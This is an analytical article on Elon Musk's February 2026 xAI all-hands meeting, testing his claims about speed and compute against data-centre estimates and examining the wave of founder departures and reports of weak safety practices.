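# Musk's February 2026 xAI all-hands meeting: what was said about speed, departures and new products, and what followed

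## The meeting of 10 February 2026 and how its recording became public

On the evening of Tuesday 10 February 2026, Elon Musk and nearly twenty colleagues spoke to the staff of xAI, his artificial intelligence company, at an all-hands meeting. The next day xAI posted a 45-minute video of it on X, the social network it owns. The speakers reviewed what the company had built, explained a new internal structure and thanked the people who had left. Their predictions included a leading coding model within two to three months and AI videos of up to 20 minutes by the end of the year.

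### xAI at the start of February 2026

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers. Its best-known product is Grok, a family of language models and the chatbot built on them. In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in an all-stock deal that valued X at $33 billion after debt and xAI at $80 billion. Grok still trailed the leading chatbots in January 2026, when its website drew about 3.4% of chatbot web traffic, against 64.5% for ChatGPT and 21.5% for Google's Gemini, according to Similarweb figures in Reuters' *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026).

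On Monday 2 February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced that it had bought xAI, which became a wholly owned subsidiary. Musk's stated reason was that AI could only keep growing if its data centres moved into space. Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, reported the next morning that SpaceX had not disclosed the terms. The standard valuations soon became $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI, a total of $1.25 trillion. Shaikh (2026), in *Elon Musk Says 'Maybe We'll Meet Aliens,' Reaffirms Lunar Mass Driver*, instead put SpaceX at $800 billion, which does not fit the $1.25 trillion total in the same sentence of that article.

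SpaceX was then preparing to go public, perhaps as early as June, and Musk reportedly hoped to raise $50 billion. Prospective investors therefore had a reason to care what he told xAI's staff in February. Gizmodo printed the end of the speech verbatim for them in *‘We’ll Find the Remnants of Ancient Alien Civilizations’* and told them to think hard about how the chief executive sounded. SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, in the largest initial public offering up to that date.

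xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026 and to SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, in October, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "AI."

Two xAI founders announced their resignations that week. Tony Wu, who led work on reasoning, did so on Monday 9 February, and Jimmy Ba, who oversaw research and safety, followed on Tuesday, the day of the meeting. Their departures left six of the twelve original founders, counting Musk. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted at least six other researchers who had left in the preceding weeks. According to Business Today (2026), xAI had originally scheduled the meeting for the week before, so the company did not call it in response to the two resignations.

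### What the speakers covered, in order

The sequence is easiest to follow in a transcript of a YouTuber's shortened copy of the video, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), though its wording is unreliable in places.

Musk opened by saying that xAI ranked first in voice, in image and video generation, and in forecasting, and that it was generating more images and video than all its competitors combined. He said it had the first training cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and was "about to" reach a million H100 equivalents, meaning a mix of chips with the combined computing power of a million H100s. He argued that a technology company's current position matters less than its velocity and acceleration, and that no rival was close to xAI on that measure.

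He also said xAI was two and a half years old, "basically a toddler". That is about right counting from its public announcement in July 2023, but the company was founded in March 2023, which made it one month short of three.

Musk then turned to the reorganisation, comparing a growing company to an organism that starts as a single cell and develops organs and limbs. He said some people suit the early stages better than the later ones, and he thanked those who had left. xAI had already made the change by then. In a post on X on 11 February, which Finviz's *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization* (2026) reproduced, Musk dated the reorganisation to "a few days ago" and said it had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", which is blunter than anything he told the meeting.

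The new structure had four product teams, with infrastructure groups underneath them. Reuters named the four leaders.

Aman Madaan took over the main Grok model and voice, which had been separate teams. The presenters recalled that in September 2024, when OpenAI already had a chatbot that people could talk to, xAI had no voice model. They said xAI built one in six months, and that Grok was now in more than two million Tesla cars. They wanted the main model to go beyond answering questions and become a single place where people could get a legal question answered or slides made.

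Manuel Kroiss was given responsibility for coding and the company's machine learning infrastructure. By this account, Grok Code, the name used at the meeting for xAI's programming models, was already running for hours at a stretch to test complex changes to the training system, and the current generation of the model was helping to train the next. Kroiss called coding one of the highest priorities in the company. Musk then predicted that Grok Code would be state of the art in two to three months and that AI would probably write binaries directly by the end of the year. A binary is the file of machine instructions that a computer runs, which a compiler normally produces from the text that programmers write.

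Guodong Zhang stayed in charge of Imagine, the image and video generator. Members of the team said they had started almost from nothing six months earlier and that users were now making close to 50 million videos a day. They said users had also made 6 billion images in the previous 30 days, and compared this with the 1 billion in 30 days that Google had reported for its own image model, Nano Banana. One member expected models to be able to produce 10- or 20-minute videos in one go by the end of the year.

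Toby Pohlen led Macrohard, whose name is a play on Microsoft. The project aims to build AI that uses a computer as a person does, through a screen and ordinary programs, and eventually does the work of whole companies. Musk thought it would probably become xAI's most important project.

Three of these four leaders (Kroiss, Zhang and Pohlen) were among the founders, although Musk had justified the structure by saying that the company had outgrown its early stage. Pohlen left within weeks of the appointment, as Fortune (2026) reported in March, and Zhang left early that month.

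The next eight minutes or so covered the groups that support the products. Pohlen returned to speak for the engineers who keep Grok's website and programming interface running, many of whom work in London. A speaker on evaluation said xAI was bringing in specialists in medicine, finance and law to judge the models' answers. Musk said the company was moving away from the common public benchmarks, and that the only test that really mattered was whether a group of human experts found Grok extremely useful and its results correct. That is a reasonable standard for a product, but outsiders cannot check it as they can a public leaderboard. Musk had himself cited leaderboards at the start of the meeting. He also put Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopaedia, at around six million articles, compared with some seven million in the English Wikipedia.

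The machine learning infrastructure team said that when 100,000 H100s arrived to train Grok 3, the software meant to run them together broke down at around 30,000. Training at that scale runs in steps of about five seconds, and all the chips must stay synchronized during each step, even as network switches fail and processors burn out. To handle this, the team rewrote nearly half the software. About 15 people were then working on pre-training, the first and longest phase in making a language model, and perhaps seven of them worked on the training system itself. Speakers from the groups for reinforcement learning, internal tools, the JAX software library and the low-level code that runs inside the chips followed.

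Musk then switched to a live link with Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI trains Grok in the data centres it calls Colossus. Engineers described twelve data halls with about 850 miles of optical fibre in each, and showed one hall whose equipment they said had been installed in less than six weeks. The finished site would draw more than a gigawatt. Musk said the first phase was 330,000 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips, with another 220,000 to come in a second building.

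Speakers gave different accounts of how much of this computing power already existed. Musk said that xAI was about to reach a million H100 equivalents. A few minutes later, Kroiss told potential recruits that "we have" a million, and a speaker from the team that programs the chips also spoke as if xAI already had them. Musk's more cautious version is probably safer to cite.

The part on X began with growth figures of a billion dollars a year in subscriptions and more than a billion people across the company's apps. Musk said that X averaged about 600 million monthly users, and that the billion referred to people who had the app installed, most of whom open it only when there is major world news. The New York Times could not verify the 600 million figure. To bring people back daily, Musk promised a standalone version of X Chat, the network's encrypted messaging service, and a wider release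 of X Money, a payments service then in a closed beta limited to staff.

Roughly the final three and a half minutes of the video were about space, including data centres in orbit and a factory on the moon. This part got most of the headlines.

About a dozen speakers closed by asking people to come and work at xAI, which the headlines did not mention. The requests came from the Grok and coding teams, Macrohard, nearly every infrastructure group and, three times, Memphis. One Macrohard engineer told colleagues to go through their phone books and LinkedIn contacts for the smartest people they had ever worked with. The Imagine team and the speaker from X were among the few who did not recruit.

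### How the recording came out

The New York Times was the first to report on the meeting, which it heard on the Tuesday evening. It published *Elon Musk wants to build an AI satellite factory on the moon* (Conger and Mac, 2026) that night. An xAI representative did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

On Wednesday 11 February, xAI posted the video on its own X account. In the post, which Shaikh reproduced, xAI wrote that a "small and talented team" had made remarkable progress in 30 months and that the future had "never looked more exciting". The company gave no reason for making an internal meeting public, but some speakers were clearly addressing people who did not work there. Kroiss's appeal, for example, began "if you're out there and you're excited about coding".

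Much of the press dated the meeting to the Wednesday. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) says Musk told staff about the four areas "in a meeting on Wednesday", and *Elon Musk reorgs xAI amid talent X-odus* (Oreskovic, 2026) took the date from Bloomberg. The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs* also gives Wednesday and credits Reuters, but the Reuters article dates only the announcement of the reorganisation, not the meeting.

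The meeting almost certainly took place on Tuesday. The Times listened to it live, whereas the outlets that date it to Wednesday were working from a video that appeared that day. There was only one meeting, since the remarks that Conger and Mac quoted, on moving faster than anyone else and on what an intelligence "of that scale" would think about, appear almost word for word in the recording.

The Times called the meeting an "hourlong talk", but the video runs 45 minutes. The Times may have rounded loosely, or xAI may have left part of the meeting out of the video. The published accounts do not settle which, so the video may not show everything the staff heard.

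### Quoting from the meeting

The transcript is less reliable than its tidy layout suggests. Software generated it from a copy of the recording that a YouTuber had edited to remove silences, and it gets names badly wrong. Kroiss appears as "Mro", "Macro" and "Micro" within three minutes. The speaker listed as "Gone", whom a colleague then calls "Goran", is very likely Guodong Zhang. The transcript also has an engineer in Memphis aiming for "the highest PUE in the industry". PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, so the highest figure would be the worst. Only the video can show whether the speaker or the software made the mistake.

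The transcript also gets ordinary words wrong. In it, Musk hopes that "we'll find some civilizations" that lasted for millions of years. A Gizmodo journalist who transcribed the same passage by ear wrote "see" instead of "find", as did Shaikh.

The greater risk of error begins at 38 minutes 43 seconds, when Musk has just finished and the YouTuber's own commentary follows on the same page in the same format. Readers can easily mistake errors in the commentary for xAI's claims. For example, the Imagine team said 6 billion images in 30 days, but the YouTuber says 6 billion a day.

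Press reports are more reliable on the wording than on who was speaking. Reuters quoted Musk as saying that xAI was hiring, that it was "not an easy place to work" and that the company had "interstellar ambitions". The Deep Dive also attributed these words to Musk the same week. In the transcript, a presenter from the Grok team says them and then calls joining xAI "an opportunity of a lifetime", which Musk, as the company's founder, is unlikely to have said.

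## The claim that xAI was moving faster than every rival

Musk turned to speed right after listing xAI's achievements. According to the transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, he said that what matters for a technology company is its velocity and acceleration, "not the position at any point in time", and that a company moving faster than all others in its field will be the leader. He then said that xAI was moving faster than any other company and that "no one's even close".

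Musk's statement combines a general principle about who will lead with a factual claim about xAI in February 2026, and either could be true without the other. The principle suited xAI, which was far behind in chatbot traffic, because it makes a company's current position irrelevant. Musk supported the factual claim by saying that rivals were five, ten or even twenty years old and had started with far more people and resources, yet xAI had come first in many areas within a few years. That suggests xAI's average speed since 2023 was high, but not that it was still the fastest in February 2026.

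### When the faster company does not catch up

In the simplest case, a leader and a follower each improve at a constant rate. If the leader starts at 100 points on some measure of capability and gains 2 a month, while the follower starts at 90 and gains 3, they draw level at 120 after 10 months and the follower leads from then on. The starting scores alone don't show who will lead later.

Now let the leader's monthly gain rise by 0.2 points each month, while the follower keeps gaining a steady 3. After t months the leader has 100 + 2t + 0.1t² points and the follower has 90 + 3t, so the gap between them is

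10 − t + 0.1t²

For five months the follower gains faster than the leader, and the gap narrows to 7.5 points. By then the leader is also gaining 3 points a month, and its pace keeps increasing. The gap is back to 10 points in month ten, when the follower would have caught up under the simple forecast, and it reaches 12.4 points after a year.

The follower in this example could truthfully have said on the first day that it was moving faster than the leader, but it would never have caught up. To pass the leader, it would have to gain more than 4 points a month, over twice the leader's starting speed, and it would then fall behind again unless it also kept accelerating.

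The starting position also matters, contrary to Musk's version of the principle. If the follower began only 2 points behind, with everything else unchanged, it would catch up in less than three months. In general, a follower that starts G behind, with speed advantage v and acceleration disadvantage a, can catch up only if v² is at least 2aG. Forecasting who will lead therefore requires all three numbers. Musk mentioned both velocity and acceleration, but he based his conclusion on velocity alone and gave no figure for either.

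There are reasons to expect the leading AI companies to accelerate. Kroiss described Grok Code's part in training its successor as an "exponential takeoff". If he was right that models can speed up the development of their successors, the company with the best models should benefit most. Revenue has a similar effect, since a company with more paying customers can afford more chips.

Companies that are behind also have the advantage of being able to copy the leaders. In April 2026, during the trial of Musk v. Altman, Musk said xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Copying can make a company very fast while it is behind, but it helps much less once the company leads, so a follower's speed is a poor guide to how fast it would move in front.

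### How much compute xAI had

Compute is the easiest part of the factual claim to check, because data centres are visible from space. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimates their capacity from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its figures support Musk's claim that xAI had the first training cluster of 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis data centre, reached that size in early September 2024, when the previous largest, Google's Papillion site, had the equivalent of about 80,000. Such estimates can easily be off by 30%, but even a larger Google site would not have been a cluster of H100s, because Google mostly uses chips of its own design.

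xAI doubled Colossus 1 by February 2025, lost the record that June and did not regain it for about a year. These are the largest single sites in the same data, with the last row taken from a later estimate for Colossus 2, xAI's second and larger Memphis site:

| Date | Largest site | Main user | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
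| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | Anthropic | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | Anthropic | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,110,000 |

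On the day of the meeting, the largest site was the one in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Each of xAI's two Memphis sites had about 280,000 H100 equivalents. An engineer speaking from Memphis said it had the largest compute on the planet, which was true only if the two sites counted as one. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that xAI ran into delays in the connection and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1, one of the two Memphis sites, to its other data centres.

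Together the two sites came to about 560,000 H100 equivalents, a little over half of the million that Kroiss told recruits xAI already had. Musk's statement that xAI was "about to" have a million was closer to the truth. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) tracks the second site's growth using chip counts from the prospectus SpaceX filed before going public. The site had 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips running by October 2025. It added 110,000 newer GB300s by early April 2026 and at least 220,000 more by mid-June. Each chip counts as roughly two and a half H100s, so the site passed a million H100 equivalents about four months after the meeting.

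The satellite images are weeks apart, so the second batch may have started up before 10 February. That would raise the total that day to about 840,000, still short of a million.

Musk planned for 330,000 Blackwell chips plus another 220,000, for a total of 550,000, or about 1.4 million H100 equivalents. By mid-June, xAI had 440,000 of them running, four-fifths of the plan. In the transcript, an engineer in Memphis says 300,000 chips were available on the day of the meeting, but the first two batches in the prospectus total 220,000.

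xAI's Colossus 2 was probably the first single site to reach a million H100 equivalents, as Epoch AI did not expect Meta's Prometheus to reach that size until October, or OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene until November. But several companies had passed a million across all their sites before the meeting. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under a million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 615,000 for xAI. The ranges are wide, but xAI probably had the fewest of the five.

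Musk said a million "in training", whereas these totals also include the chips that answer users' questions. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research in 2025, so it may have had fewer than a million for research. But xAI may not have reached a million in training either, because Anthropic started using part of Colossus 2 in June, the month in which Epoch AI first puts the site above a million.

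These figures describe position, which by Musk's own argument is the wrong thing to look at, so growth over 2025 is a better test. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI went from 384,000 H100 equivalents to 1.74 million during the year, and Anthropic went from 209,000 to 1.19 million. xAI ended the year with 615,000, so it cannot have added more than that. OpenAI added more than twice that number, and Anthropic at least 1.5 times.

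xAI compares better with its rivals in percentage terms, but not well enough to support the claim that "no one's even close". If it began 2025 with only the original 100,000 H100s, it grew about sixfold, slightly ahead of Anthropic. If it had already expanded Colossus 1 to 200,000 GPUs, it grew about threefold, more slowly than both rivals.

### How fast xAI could build

xAI has a much better case on construction. At the meeting Musk said that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had said many times in interviews that nobody gets AI compute online faster than xAI. Huang sells chips to xAI and has every reason to flatter a large customer. On the other hand, as the YouTuber who edited the recording pointed out, he sells to xAI's competitors too, and they can hardly have enjoyed hearing it.

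xAI's record of building data centers supports Musk's claim. The company built Colossus 1 in 122 days, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. For its second site, xAI bought a Memphis warehouse in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts of capacity there six months later. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* described that pace as faster than any competitor's. The article relied on the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* concluded that xAI's early success had not been a fluke and that it was about to overtake most rivals on compute again.

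Those accounts were somewhat premature. SemiAnalysis itself warned of a lag between a finished data centre and working chips. Epoch AI's satellite record fits that warning. On 8 September 2025 the site had enough cooling equipment for 200 megawatts, but its gas turbines were not yet fully connected, and it had no working compute until October. Bisnow also thought the site might reach a full gigawatt three months after the first 200 megawatts, but it was at 239 megawatts in January 2026 and had reached 946 by June.

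The whole process was still quick, taking less than sixteen months from February 2025, when workers began clearing land beside the warehouse. Between mid-January and mid-June 2026, Colossus 2 gained more than 800,000 H100 equivalents, nearly twice as much as any other site in Epoch AI's data. Musk's claim would have proved correct in the months after the meeting if he had limited it to single data centres. Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

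Amazon's New Carlisle site drew slightly more power than Colossus 2 in November, at 1,037 megawatts against 946, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 gets more computing from each megawatt because its chips are newer.

Some of xAI's speed came from its willingness to generate its own electricity before others would have been comfortable doing so. The company put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done this to get faster approval. It had already installed dozens at its Memphis facilities, where civil rights groups protested about air pollution (Free Malaysia Today, *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*, 2026). In April 2026 the NAACP and other groups sued, alleging that xAI was running Colossus 2 without the required federal air permits. Comparisons of building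 times should account for that legal risk, since a rival that waits for permits will look slower.

Musk grew more confident about construction as the year went on. In August he compared SpaceX's position in data centres to the New York Yankees playing a Little League team. He called data centres a "trivial problem" next to what the company's rocket engineers did every day (Fortune, *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors*, 2026).

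### Whether Grok kept pace

Fast construction helps an AI company only if it leads to better models. In 2025 xAI was using less than half the capacity of Colossus 1, according to 凤凰网. A shortage of chips was therefore not holding Grok back, at least that year.

At the meeting, Musk listed areas where he said xAI ranked first. These claims may have been correct, but they are weak evidence because he named no test for voice or forecasting. A presenter said that xAI's voice product had surpassed OpenAI's within six months, but did not say on what measure. The forecasting result was for a model listed in the transcript as "Grok 420". Musk later described Grok 4.2, apparently the same model, as still "coming out", so xAI seems to have been claiming first place for a model that most people could not yet use.

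The first-place claims also fit poorly with Musk's argument about speed, because a ranking measures position rather than speed. The voice and image teams came closer to describing speed when both said they had gone from almost nothing to leading products within about a year. That is impressive, though other companies had already shown that such products were possible.

The release dates of Grok's main versions are a rough measure of xAI's acceleration. xAI released the first Grok in November 2023, Grok-2 nine months later, Grok-3 six months after that, and Grok-4 in July 2025, less than five months after Grok-3. Up to that point the company was speeding up. But at the end of May 2026, more than ten months after Grok-4, Free Malaysia Today still described Grok as in its fourth generation. This suggests that the acceleration had stopped well before Musk cited it, though the evidence is weak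 because version numbers are partly marketing and xAI improved its models between them.

In March, about a month after the meeting, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with his claim in February that xAI was moving faster than every rival. Some of xAI's staff, meanwhile, were using Claude for their own programming, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026).

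### Renting Colossus to competitors

At the meeting, Musk called a compute advantage "fundamental to any AI company's success". By May, SpaceX was renting some of xAI's computing capacity to Anthropic.

In 2025, executives suggested renting out idle capacity, and Musk turned them down. He changed his mind in April 2026, when Anthropic approached him, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). By June, the rent for Colossus 1 was $1.25 billion a month, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Constantin. The report attributed the deal to xAI's difficulties in connecting Colossus 1 to its newer sites.

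Musk described the arrangement differently, writing that it was a short-term deal and that "We might need it back at some point". The deal then grew. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in November, lists several agreements that the two companies signed or amended between May and October, worth up to $120.5 billion and running into 2029. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the monthly bill will be about $3.1 billion, close to xAI's revenue of $3.2 billion for all of 2025.

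Musk's description is still defensible on one point, because SpaceX could take the chips back fairly quickly if it were willing to give up the income. Either company can cancel on 90 days' written notice after initial fixed periods that end in January and March 2027.

Google became a customer as well. According to SpaceX's filings, its contract covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips for $920 million a month, from October 2026 to June 2029. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) gives approximately $800 million, but the filings are the better source. Their figure works out at around $8,400 per chip per month. At that price, Anthropic's $3.1 billion would rent some 370,000 chips, nearly as many as Colossus 2 had running in June. The real number could be quite different, because older chips should be cheaper, but SpaceX is clearly renting out a large share of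 what it built.

On a favourable reading, this is strong evidence of xAI's building speed, since two of the strongest AI developers in the world are paying billions of dollars for data centres that xAI built faster than they could get them elsewhere. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, said that SpaceX was earning far more from renting out compute than from Grok, and that renting might well be the more profitable use of its servers in the short term. The AI division now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and in November SpaceX announced plans to spend another $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas.

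The rentals weaken the claim about leadership. In the worked example, xAI is the follower, and it is renting the leader chips that can help it speed up. Anthropic can use them to train better models and serve more customers, then spend the proceeds on more chips. The deal may be excellent business for SpaceX's shareholders and still make Grok less likely to ever lead.

### What Musk told his staff in August and afterwards

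In mid-August Musk spoke by video to the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX had just finished buying. According to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, he told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he was not used to losing. Pearl, citing the same report, adds that Musk praised Anthropic and contrasted the AI unit with Tesla and SpaceX, which he called dominant in their fields.

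The account comes from five anonymous insiders, and the best-known line, about not being used to losing, is a paraphrase. But it agrees with what Musk had written publicly in March.

A company that was the fastest in February could still be behind in August, as the worked example shows. But Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that Grok desperately needed to catch up, not that xAI was behind but closing in. "Fallen behind" also suggests that a gap had opened or widened, whereas the fastest company should be gaining on its rivals.

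According to 凤凰网's summary of a New York Times report from 23 November, Musk had posted figures in a group chat of several hundred AI engineers to show them that the company trailed its rivals. One day in August he briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) reports the same name. He told some engineers to justify their chip use every week, and warned that anyone who wasted chips while the company was losing might be fired.

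This evidence is stronger than the account of the Cursor meeting because the Times saw the internal messages. The new title was obviously meant to sting and is not a sober assessment of Grok. The weekly reports are more informative. In February, Musk's staff were offering recruits a million H100 equivalents to work with. By autumn, engineers had to explain why they should have chips that a competitor would pay for, and Kitson reports that Musk was pressing technical staff to think about revenue per chip more than benchmark scores.

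Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive, became xAI's president in April. At a staff meeting in November, he said several times that the company was behind Anthropic, by then one of its largest customers.

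## The departures that Musk put down to the company's stage

Musk spent only a few sentences of the meeting on the people who had left xAI. In the transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, he compared a growing company to a developing organism, then said that some people are "better suited for the early stages of a company" than for the later ones. He thanked those who had left for "getting us this far" and wished them well.

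In Musk's account, the departures were a side effect of the company's success, and nobody had failed or fallen out with him. That is plausible in general, since someone who thrives among thirty colleagues may dislike working among a thousand. Whether it explains what happened at xAI depends on who left, whether they chose to, and whether people stopped leaving once the new structure was in place.

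### Musk's post the next day

Nobody in the recording mentions layoffs. Musk spoke of people who had "departed", which could mean that they resigned or were dismissed. The next day he wrote on X that the reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people", so xAI had dismissed at least some of them. According to Finviz, he said in the same post that the aim was "to improve speed of execution" and that xAI was "hiring aggressively", so saving money was probably not the main reason.

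Some news reports merged the speech and the post. Musk did not describe the departures as layoffs in the video, though BusinessGhana's *xAI lays out interplanetary ambitions in public all hands*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, says he did. Conger and Mac, who listened live and published before the post appeared, wrote only that he had "hinted at" the loss of early employees.

According to Briefly's *Elon Musk holds xAI all-hands meeting after a wave of staff departures*, a summary of a press report, Musk told staff that the people who had left were not necessary for xAI's future. He says nothing so blunt in the 45-minute video that xAI published. The line may be a loose paraphrase of his remark about later stages, or it may come from an unpublished part of the meeting, since the Times described an event longer than the video.

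### How many people left, and how many xAI dismissed

Musk did not say how many people were dismissed or which departures were voluntary, so journalists counted farewell posts, and their totals differ. Nolan counted at least six departing researchers besides Wu and Ba. Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* reports that at least seven technical staff had left since the start of the year, but that xAI had not confirmed that any of them had worked there. The Deep Dive counted at least ten engineers who announced their exits within a week, though some had left weeks earlier.

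People who had left quietly in January had a reason to post once two founders had said goodbye in public, so the week's announcements may make the departures look more sudden than they were. TechCrunch reported that strangers were joking on X that they were also leaving xAI. It put the company's headcount at more than 1,000, so ten engineers were about 1% of the staff, and said the departures were unlikely to affect xAI's capabilities in the short term.

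But these counts miss everyone who left without posting, which may include many of the people xAI dismissed. Nobody has published a breakdown of dismissals and resignations. The farewell posts reveal little about which were which, because people who lose their jobs also write about new chapters. At Musk's companies, the distinction is unclear in any case. Wayt wrote in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* that when Musk is focused on a problem, he either fires people or "makes their lives so miserable they quit".

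### The six founders who had gone by then

Six founders had left by the night of the meeting, five of them within about a year. The dates and reasons below come from Nolan, NBC News' *Musk addresses wave of departures from xAI* and APH Networks' *Elon Musk's xAI Is Having Trouble Holding on to Cofounders*, which reprints a PCMag report.

| Founder | Left or announced exit | Stated reason or next step |
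|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic (infrastructure) | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | None in Nolan's account |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | To start a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu (reasoning) | 9 February 2026 | "time for my next chapter" |
| Jimmy Ba (research and safety) | 10 February 2026 | "time to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture" |

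Ba's phrase is a machine learning joke: a gradient gives the direction in which training should adjust a model. It could mean almost anything.

Musk's explanation doesn't fit some of these people well. Yang left because of his health. Kosic went to OpenAI, an older and larger company, so he almost certainly wasn't looking for a company at an earlier stage. The explanation fits Wu better, since he wrote in his farewell that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains", which suggests he would rather work in one.

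Some of the engineers felt the same way. Vahid Kazemi, a researcher who quit just before SpaceX bought xAI, told NBC that a small AI company can grow faster than "a trillion-dollar space company", according to Newser. TechCrunch reported that at least three of the people leaving were starting something together. Another former employee announced an AI infrastructure company called Nuraline, which he was founding with ex-colleagues. (Hang Gao, one of the better-known engineers to announce his exit that week, appears in Nolan's article without a reason.)

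There is decent evidence that some people preferred a small company. Kazemi described xAI as no longer right for him, which is slightly different from Musk's description of people who no longer suited the company. Kazemi also mentioned 12-hour days, which are more typical of a young start-up than of a mature firm.

xAI had also lost its general counsel, its chief financial officer and its head of product engineering over the previous year, according to Nolan. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, left in July 2025, and by February nobody had replaced her. A growing company usually needs more lawyers, finance chiefs and experienced managers, so these exits are the opposite of what Musk's explanation would lead one to expect.

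At the meeting, Musk's own staff also undercut his claim that xAI had outgrown its early stage, by presenting it to recruits as a company still in that stage. A speaker from the infrastructure team appealed to engineers who did not want to be one of a thousand people in a bigger organisation, and told them "We are still a very small team". A presenter from the Grok team promised recruits no organisational overhead and said they would not have to write documents before getting things done.

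### "Stuck in the catch-up phase"

Three days after the meeting, two former employees gave a much less flattering account in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), an article for The Verge. Both spoke to Field on condition of anonymity. One had left earlier in the year and the other before the reorganisation.

The first said that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase". He said the staff iterated very fast but never produced a "step function change" over what OpenAI or Anthropic had already released. The second said that xAI could not beat OpenAI by doing what OpenAI had done a year earlier. He thought the company made almost no risky bets and would not try anything that had not been done before.

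These two accepted Musk's claim that xAI's engineers were working quickly, but said the engineers were repeating work others had already done. That is a good reason for an ambitious researcher to leave a company of any size.

In August, Musk himself admitted that xAI had fallen behind, according to The Information. This supports their view of the company's position and shows that the frustration over catching up had a real basis, but it does not prove that the frustration drove people out in February.

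Kazemi wrote publicly that all AI labs "are building the exact same thing, and it's boring", and that he was therefore starting something new. His complaint was about the whole industry, so it would be as much a reason to leave OpenAI as xAI.

Field's first source also said that leaders disagreed about which features to build, and that their infighting sometimes held up progress. According to the source, many decisions about what to release happened in a group chat on X that included Musk and the whole company. This is evidence that the disorder started at the top, but it is also perhaps the best evidence for Musk's claim that xAI needed a new structure, because such a chat may work for thirty people but is a strange way to run a company of a thousand.

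Electrek (2026) wrote that Ba resigned amid reported tensions over demands to improve the models' performance. If so, Musk and his critics agreed that Grok was behind but disagreed about who was to blame. In his own post, though, Ba thanked Musk and promised to "continue to stay close as a friend of the team".

### Safety and sexual content

Field's first source also said that many people at xAI had become disillusioned with its focus on sexual content and its disregard for safety. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. According to him, the company had let its safety team go, and little review remained for new models beyond basic filters for things like child sexual abuse material.

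The second source said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in either the image model or the chatbot. He said engineers pushed changes straight to the public product, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. He also claimed that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because Musk regarded safety as censorship. The source was anonymous, and former employees often have grievances, but two people described much the same thing, and Field noted that The Washington Post had reported on xAI's weak safety work earlier that month. There had also just been a scandal over sexual images of real people that Grok made without their consent.

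Part of the account could easily be checked against the company's new organisation chart, which Musk published on X. Field found no safety team on it, though individuals may still have been doing safety work inside other teams.

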